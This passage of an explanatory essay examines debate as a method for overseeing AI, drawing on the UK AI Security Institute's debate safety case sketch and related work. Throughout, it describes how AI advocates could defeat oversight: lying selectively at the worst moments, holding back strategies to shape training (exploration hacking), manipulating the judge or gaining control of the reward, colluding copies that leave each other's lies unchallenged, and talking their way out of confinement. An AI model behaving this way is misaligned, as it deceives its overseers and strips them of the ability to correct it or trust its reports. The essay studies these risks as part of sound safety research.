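If both advocates have unlimited ability, the proposer wins exactly when it has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

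Suppose people might face 1,000 questions, all equally common, and ε is 1%. The critic can rewrite ten answers. An argument that needs all five of its judgments to be right will lose, because the critic will rewrite one of them. An argument that rests on the majority of 31 separate judgments, all in its favour, still wins by 21 to 10. If ε were 2%, the critic could rewrite 20 answers, and this second argument would lose too.

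The rule might have to cover far more questions than anyone could list. Irving suggests instead using a saved copy of the critic, as in cross-examination. The organisers ask the copy whether it would reject a given question, then reset it. They can test it on a random sample of questions to check that it does not reject too many. But this requires the copy to have worked out its strategy before the debate begins.

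The fraction also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained advocates ask them almost entirely strange questions from that 1%. The organisers can observe what trained advocates ask, but may not know the normal mix. Whichever questions are counted, the limit on errors remains an assumption about people.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could set ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check people against. Irving replied that if the mix of questions is known, teams of experts with more time could answer a sample more accurately, which would give an estimate of ordinary judges' errors. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on the work they need done, and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this second option is not great. It finds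 the highest error rate at which the protocol still makes progress, and people's real error rate could be higher.

Another, harder objection from the discussion is that some questions depend on a few very specific judgments, which make up a tiny share of everything people might be asked. The critic could rewrite all of them and stay well within the limit, so human judgments could never help the proposer win such a question, even if the people consulted were always right.

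### When a jury helps

Voudouris proposes having several people judge each debate as a different partial remedy. A second judge may notice what the first always misses, but this works only if the judges' errors are largely uncorrelated.

If three jurors are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³), and exactly two are wrong 9.6% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8). A majority vote is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one juror. If all three are wrong on exactly the same questions, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as one juror.

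Most real juries would fall in between. Suppose all jurors get the same 10% of questions wrong, and each independently errs on one in nine of the rest. Each juror is again wrong 20% of the time.

| The jurors' errors | One juror is wrong | The majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 10.4% |
| Half shared, half independent | 20% | 13.1% |
| All shared | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, the shared errors account for 10 of the 13.1 points. Adding jurors would remove only the other 3.1.

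*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, expresses the same limit as a formula. If *K* jurors each err with probability *e*, and ρ is the average correlation between two jurors' errors, the variance of the panel's error is

*e*(1 − *e*)(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) / *K*.

If ρ = 0, the panel's variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, but if ρ = 0.5, it never falls below half of a single juror's variance. The best panel of three models in that study beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points, because the strongest judges made most of the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues also found that panels made up of a single model were no more accurate when they were larger.

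Voudouris warns that a jury can amplify a bias that its members share. Suppose each juror is wrong on 10% of ordinary questions but on 60% of those that appeal to a common prejudice. A majority of three is then wrong on 2.8% of the ordinary questions but on 65% of the others. The jury looks like a clear improvement on a random mix of mostly ordinary questions, but an advocate that can steer every debate towards the prejudice will mislead the jury more often than it would a single juror.

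Training would encourage that steering. An advocate rewarded for winning a majority gains little from a trick that fools one juror in three, so training reinforces tricks that fool most jurors. A jury therefore removes the incentive to exploit one juror's quirks, but not the incentive to exploit biases that most jurors share. The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that people do share biases.

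Nobody yet knows how best to assemble such a jury. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists as open problems whether it helps to pool several people's verdicts, give more weight to confident jurors or let jurors discuss the case first. Experiments that average over ordinary debates can answer only part of this. As Carro and colleagues note, Voudouris and two co-authors argue that a jury must be reliable in the worst case, on whatever claims a determined advocate could bring.

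## What a safety argument based on debate has to assume

Debate can make a judge more accurate on average and still leave a few errors where they do the most harm. A developer who wants to rely on it therefore needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They don't think current techniques can make a strong case, and wrote the sketch partly to find the argument's gaps. More than a year later, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that there was no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

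### Four claims about a research agent

The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers send it a question that would take a person one or two weeks to research. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues look most closely at the danger of sabotage, such as a paper with faked data that the company then uses. They assume that the agent is more capable than people, but not extremely so.

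The developers train the agent by having it debate itself, and then have to defend four claims:

| Claim | What it contributes | Where relative capability matters |
|---|---|---|
| Skill: neither side could win much more often by changing its strategy | Shows that the agent plays well enough for the next claim to apply | Each advocate must be able to answer the other with a realistic amount of computation |
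| Accuracy: agents that play this well are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions | Turns skill at debate into correct answers | The judge must be able to settle the small questions that the advocates leave to it |
| Persistence: the error rate stays below a limit *ε* in use | Carries the result from training into deployment | The agent must be unable to interfere with its own retraining |
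| Tolerance: an agent with error rate *ε* cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | Turns a low error rate into safety | A more capable agent may need fewer wrong actions to do serious harm |

The argument fails if any one of these claims is false. For example, a theorem about agents that debate well does not apply to an agent that has learned to debate badly.

### From skill to accuracy

Developers need debate for questions whose answers they don't know, so they can't check the accuracy claim by comparing the agent's answers with the truth. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine an exhaustive procedure that follows every argument and counterargument and has a judge evaluate each branch. The developers then have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure and that the procedure is nearly always right.

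Mathematicians can work on the comparison with the exhaustive procedure. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which limits errors only on average over many questions. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of problems whose guarantee holds for each individual question. The claimant breaks its claim into parts and states which are true. The challenger can win at once by showing that the claim would fail if only a few parts were wrong. Otherwise it picks a part to dispute at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

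In the earlier example of 600 drug studies, the claim can be false only if at least a quarter of the supposedly supporting studies are wrong. If the claim is false, a challenger that picks a study at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a wrong one. If the argument has five levels with the same odds, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the false claim, and about 4,700 debates raise that chance to at least 99%. Checking every branch would take about 78 trillion judgments.

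In this protocol, an honest advocate does best by following the rules whatever its opponent does, whereas in prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy can depend on the prover it faces. Li and colleagues expect their simpler incentive to make training more stable, which would also help with the skill claim.

They also prove that a protocol cannot expose such lies with substantially fewer questions if it can use only human judgments and has no information about how people reach them. Like earlier theorists, they take the human answers as given, so the result does not address whether those answers are true. Both protocols also need arguments that hold despite small errors, and UK AISI has called for experiments on this requirement because a proof may not be possible.

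The correctness of the exhaustive procedure depends mostly on the judges. Their random mistakes should cancel out over a long training run, but systematic ones will not. In the sketch, the judge is a model that imitates people, so its errors include theirs as well as its own failures to imitate them. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, for example, the simulated judges often disagreed with the people they imitated. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Researchers could measure judges' errors by running trial debates on mathematics questions with known answers, but the results might not carry over to subjects that lack such answers.

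### Checking that training has tried the winning arguments

Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model tries. Suppose a lie wins half its debates, and one reply would cut that to a tenth. An opponent that makes this reply in one debate out of a hundred will soon learn to make it every time. If it makes the reply once in a million debates and training lasts for 100,000 debates, there is about a 90% chance that the reply never appears. If it never appears, the win rates level off as they would if both sides had found their best strategies.

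The reply may be hard to find. More worryingly, the model may avoid it to influence what it learns, which researchers call exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models deliberately trained to hold back can resist reinforcement learning, although monitoring could detect them.

Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that neither advocate is missing out on much reward by leaving strategies untried. They prefer this to looking for hidden intentions, which are hard to define, because developers can measure reward. But nobody yet knows how to obtain such a guarantee. One idea is to freeze one advocate and keep training its opponent. If the frozen advocate still wins about as often, it probably has few weaknesses left to exploit, unless the opponent is holding back too. Another is to have a trusted model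 write many possible arguments and see how much better the best ones do than the advocates' own. If the trusted model is less capable than the advocates, though, this gives only a lower limit on what they could have found.

A commenter on UK AISI's post about the sketch doubts that these ideas can give a worst-case guarantee. Suppose the agent knows a password that the judge could check. Stating it would earn a high reward, but random search will not find it, so a developer would need some way to make the agent reveal what it knows. The commenter thinks this is almost as hard as aligning the agent. The commenter also expects debaters to keep improving with more training, in which case developers could not use a plateau to judge when the search had gone far enough.

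### Training that continues in use

After deployment, the agent gets questions that differ from those in training. It might also have behaved well only during training. In the sketch, the debates therefore continue after deployment and cover every answer and action, and the developers retrain the agent on the results at regular intervals.

This makes sense only where a few bad decisions do little damage before the next retraining. Paul Christiano described the idea in *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021). Let *L* be the largest loss that one decision can cause, *k* the number of decisions before retraining catches up, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than *Lk*√*T*. The average loss per decision is then at most about *Lk*/√*T*, which shrinks as *T* grows. With *k* = 100, and ignoring constant factors, the average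 is 10% of *L* after a million decisions and 1% after a hundred million. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simple models, and Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar from neural networks.

The calculation assumes that the reward is always correct. Buhl and colleagues add a term for the fraction *ε*′ of cases that debate itself gets wrong, so the average loss becomes

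*L*(*k*/√*T* + *ε*′).

If *ε*′ is 1%, the two figures above become 11% and 2% of *L*, and the limit never falls below 1%, however long the system runs. Continued training can correct errors caused by a change in the questions, but not errors that the judge rewards.

Low-stakes situations can still be dangerous. Christiano points out that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of them decisive, if people cannot understand what each one does.

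### What a one per cent error rate allows

If 1% of the agent's answers are dishonest, a job consisting of 1,000 answers will contain ten dishonest ones on average.

In one job, the agent runs 1,000 small experiments to test whether a new training method works, and the company adopts the method if most results favour it. If 600 actually do, the agent would have to misreport 101 of them to reverse the majority. In another job, the agent reviews 1,000 changes to a piece of critical software, and a single wrong approval is enough to cause a disaster.

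| | Majority of 1,000 experiments | 1,000 software reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest answers needed for serious harm | 101 | 1 |
| Chance of harm if errors fall independently | Practically zero | 99.996% |
| Chance of harm if the agent picks the worst times to lie | Up to about 10% | 100% |

Even if errors were independent, keeping the chance of disaster in the software job below 1% would require the agent to answer dishonestly no more than about once in 100,000 times.

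The last row shows the more serious problem for the sketch. An agent could report every experiment honestly in nine jobs out of ten and misreport 101 in the tenth, and its overall error rate would still be about 1%. UK AISI's *Research Agenda* (2025) makes the general point that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, while the worst case for safety is an advanced system that controls where they occur. The agenda lists how to rule out such structure in the remaining errors as an open question.

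Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as possible, rather than being harmless or random, and then ask whether the agent can commit enough errors in a single job. The developers reset the data centre to stop the agent from building up a plan over several jobs, though copies of the same system might make matching choices without communicating. The developers also hold several extra debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passes all of them. As with juries, repetition does not help if the judge makes the same error about the paper every time.

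Where a single action can be disastrous, the tolerance claim is false by definition, and the persistence claim fails because retraining comes after the damage. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the case by debating many possible actions before the agent takes any of them. They also think it plausible that people make fewer errors where the consequences are worse. They offer both ideas as research directions and say they are far from confident in them. More immediately, they hope that carefully confined systems could do useful safety research while the stakes are still low.

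### Influence outside the debate

In *The “AI Debate” Debate*, Michael Cohen argues that a capable enough advocate has more to gain from influencing the judge's situation than from arguing well, because good arguments only improve its chances, while control over whoever gives the verdict would guarantee a win. The danger grows the further ahead the advocate plans. Cohen thinks an advocate that cared only about the judge's next response would almost certainly be safe, but it would also be useless. Developers could start with short debates and lengthen them until they become useful, but the length at which they become dangerous might vary widely by topic.

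*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect such behaviour. An agent that learns its goal from rewards cannot tell from experience whether the reward stands for something people want or is itself the goal. In a debate, an advocate receives the same reward for persuading the judge as for gaining control of the verdict. The analysis concerns an idealised agent, so it does not show how soon real systems might act this way.

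Defenders of debate reply that the rewards are zero-sum. One advocate's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's attempts to manipulate the judge. Cohen objects that both advocates might be making such attempts. He compares them to two basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite sides. Their shots sometimes collide, but sooner or later one is likely to go in. If each advocate made one attempt per debate, and its opponent had a 90% chance of blocking it, the chance of at least one attempt succeeding within ten debates would be 88%. Zero-sum rewards give advocates a motive to block each other, but nobody has measured how often very capable advocates would succeed.

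Cohen's remedy is to restrict contact between the debate and the outside world. The judge sits in a sealed room with the computer, and the debate ends when the judge leaves. The reward is settled by then, so an advocate gains nothing from what happens outside. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) prove a version of this in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* for a single agent that maximises its reward one episode at a time. The agent eventually learns that events outside the room do not affect its reward, so it has no incentive to shape them.

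The proof assumes that the room is sealed and makes a formal assumption about how the agent models the world, which the researchers examined with experiments. It applies to an algorithm that needs far too much computation to run, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces advocates that care only about the current debate. The room removes the incentive to influence the outside world, but it doesn't make the judge harder to mislead. Cohen thinks developers could work on that problem by trial and error once the larger danger was gone.

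One commenter objected that debate's safety depends on how capable its honest answers are. Overseers want to use those answers to keep a malicious system in check, which they cannot do if the answers are much less capable than that system. If sealing the judge in a room makes debate much slower or less useful, debate could protect developers from their own advocates but not from anyone else's.

The sketch also restricts the channel by keeping the research agent offline. A second copy would advise the company's researchers in conversation, and Buhl and colleagues say this copy needs a separate argument that covers persuasion. A commenter on UK AISI's post predicted that the advocates or the simulated judge would talk their way out of the restrictions. One of the researchers agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part, but replied that other security measures might hold for a while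 and that debate would be valuable during that period for catching subtler sabotage.

### Advocates that cooperate

Two copies of one model might share an aim, such as avoiding human control, that matters more to them than winning a debate. They could then leave each other's lies unchallenged.

Zero-sum rewards, the usual reply, do not guarantee that copies will expose each other's lies. If the two rewards always add up to 1, the copies earn ½ each on average whether they expose each other's lies or protect them. Neither copy loses by protecting the other, and the developer cannot tell from the average reward which they are doing.

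Zero-sum rewards do give each advocate an incentive to break the arrangement. If exposing a lie raises an advocate's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, doing so even once earns more than staying silent, and training will reinforce it. But training can reinforce this behavior only if the advocates sometimes try it. In the comments on the sketch, a co-author gives the same answer and adds that nobody knows yet whether the proposed exploration guarantees will work. So the reply assumes that advocates will sometimes try exposing lies, which the safety case has yet to support.

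There is some evidence that present models respond to the reward as intended. In the training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, critics often agreed with the proposer early on but rarely did by the end. But nothing suggests that those models had a common aim to protect, so the result may not apply to models that have one.

Cooperation between models can also help the judge when designers ask for it. When Jiang and colleagues instructed models to work together to find the source of their disagreement, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after standard debates. This shows that an adversarial format is not always the best way to inform a judge. The experiment did not test what happens when both models would prefer the judge to be wrong.

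The simulated judge could also take part in the deception. Buhl and colleagues hope to rule this out by testing whether the judge is capable of it, since the judge needs only human-level ability in a narrow field. That argument gets weaker if developers need a more capable judge to follow more capable advocates.

### Arguments aimed at the judge's weaknesses

Even advocates that stay inside the debate and sincerely compete may try to win by manipulating the judge. A commenter on the UK AISI post finds it hard to believe that two superhuman debaters would end up explaining difficult truths, and expects a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead.

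One of the sketch's authors replied that debate narrows to a single point, so an advocate can lose on one exposed inconsistency and cannot hide it among many other claims. This has been proved for idealised advocates and a judge who settles the last point correctly. There is little evidence for real advocates, because most experiments have used simple debates with few levels. The same author was also unsure that it would work in practice.

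The reply has a gap even in theory, because prover-estimator debate does not check whether an advocate uses a word in the same sense throughout. The liar's trick in the ice-cube puzzle could therefore still work. Buhl and colleagues hope that somebody can combine the protocol with cross-examination, which catches such shifts in meaning.

Another commenter worries that more capable advocates will raise questions nobody has considered, which people will answer confusedly or need years of philosophical work to answer well. One of the researchers suggests that debate could at least identify such questions. Physicists knew roughly under what conditions they had tested Newton's theory before they had a better one, and a judge might likewise recognise that a question lies outside the range where human judgment has proved reliable. The system would then report that it cannot answer, even if the advocates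 know the answer. The researcher admits that this limits what people can get from the system, and that the limit is acceptable only if nobody needs those answers to keep up with less restricted rivals.
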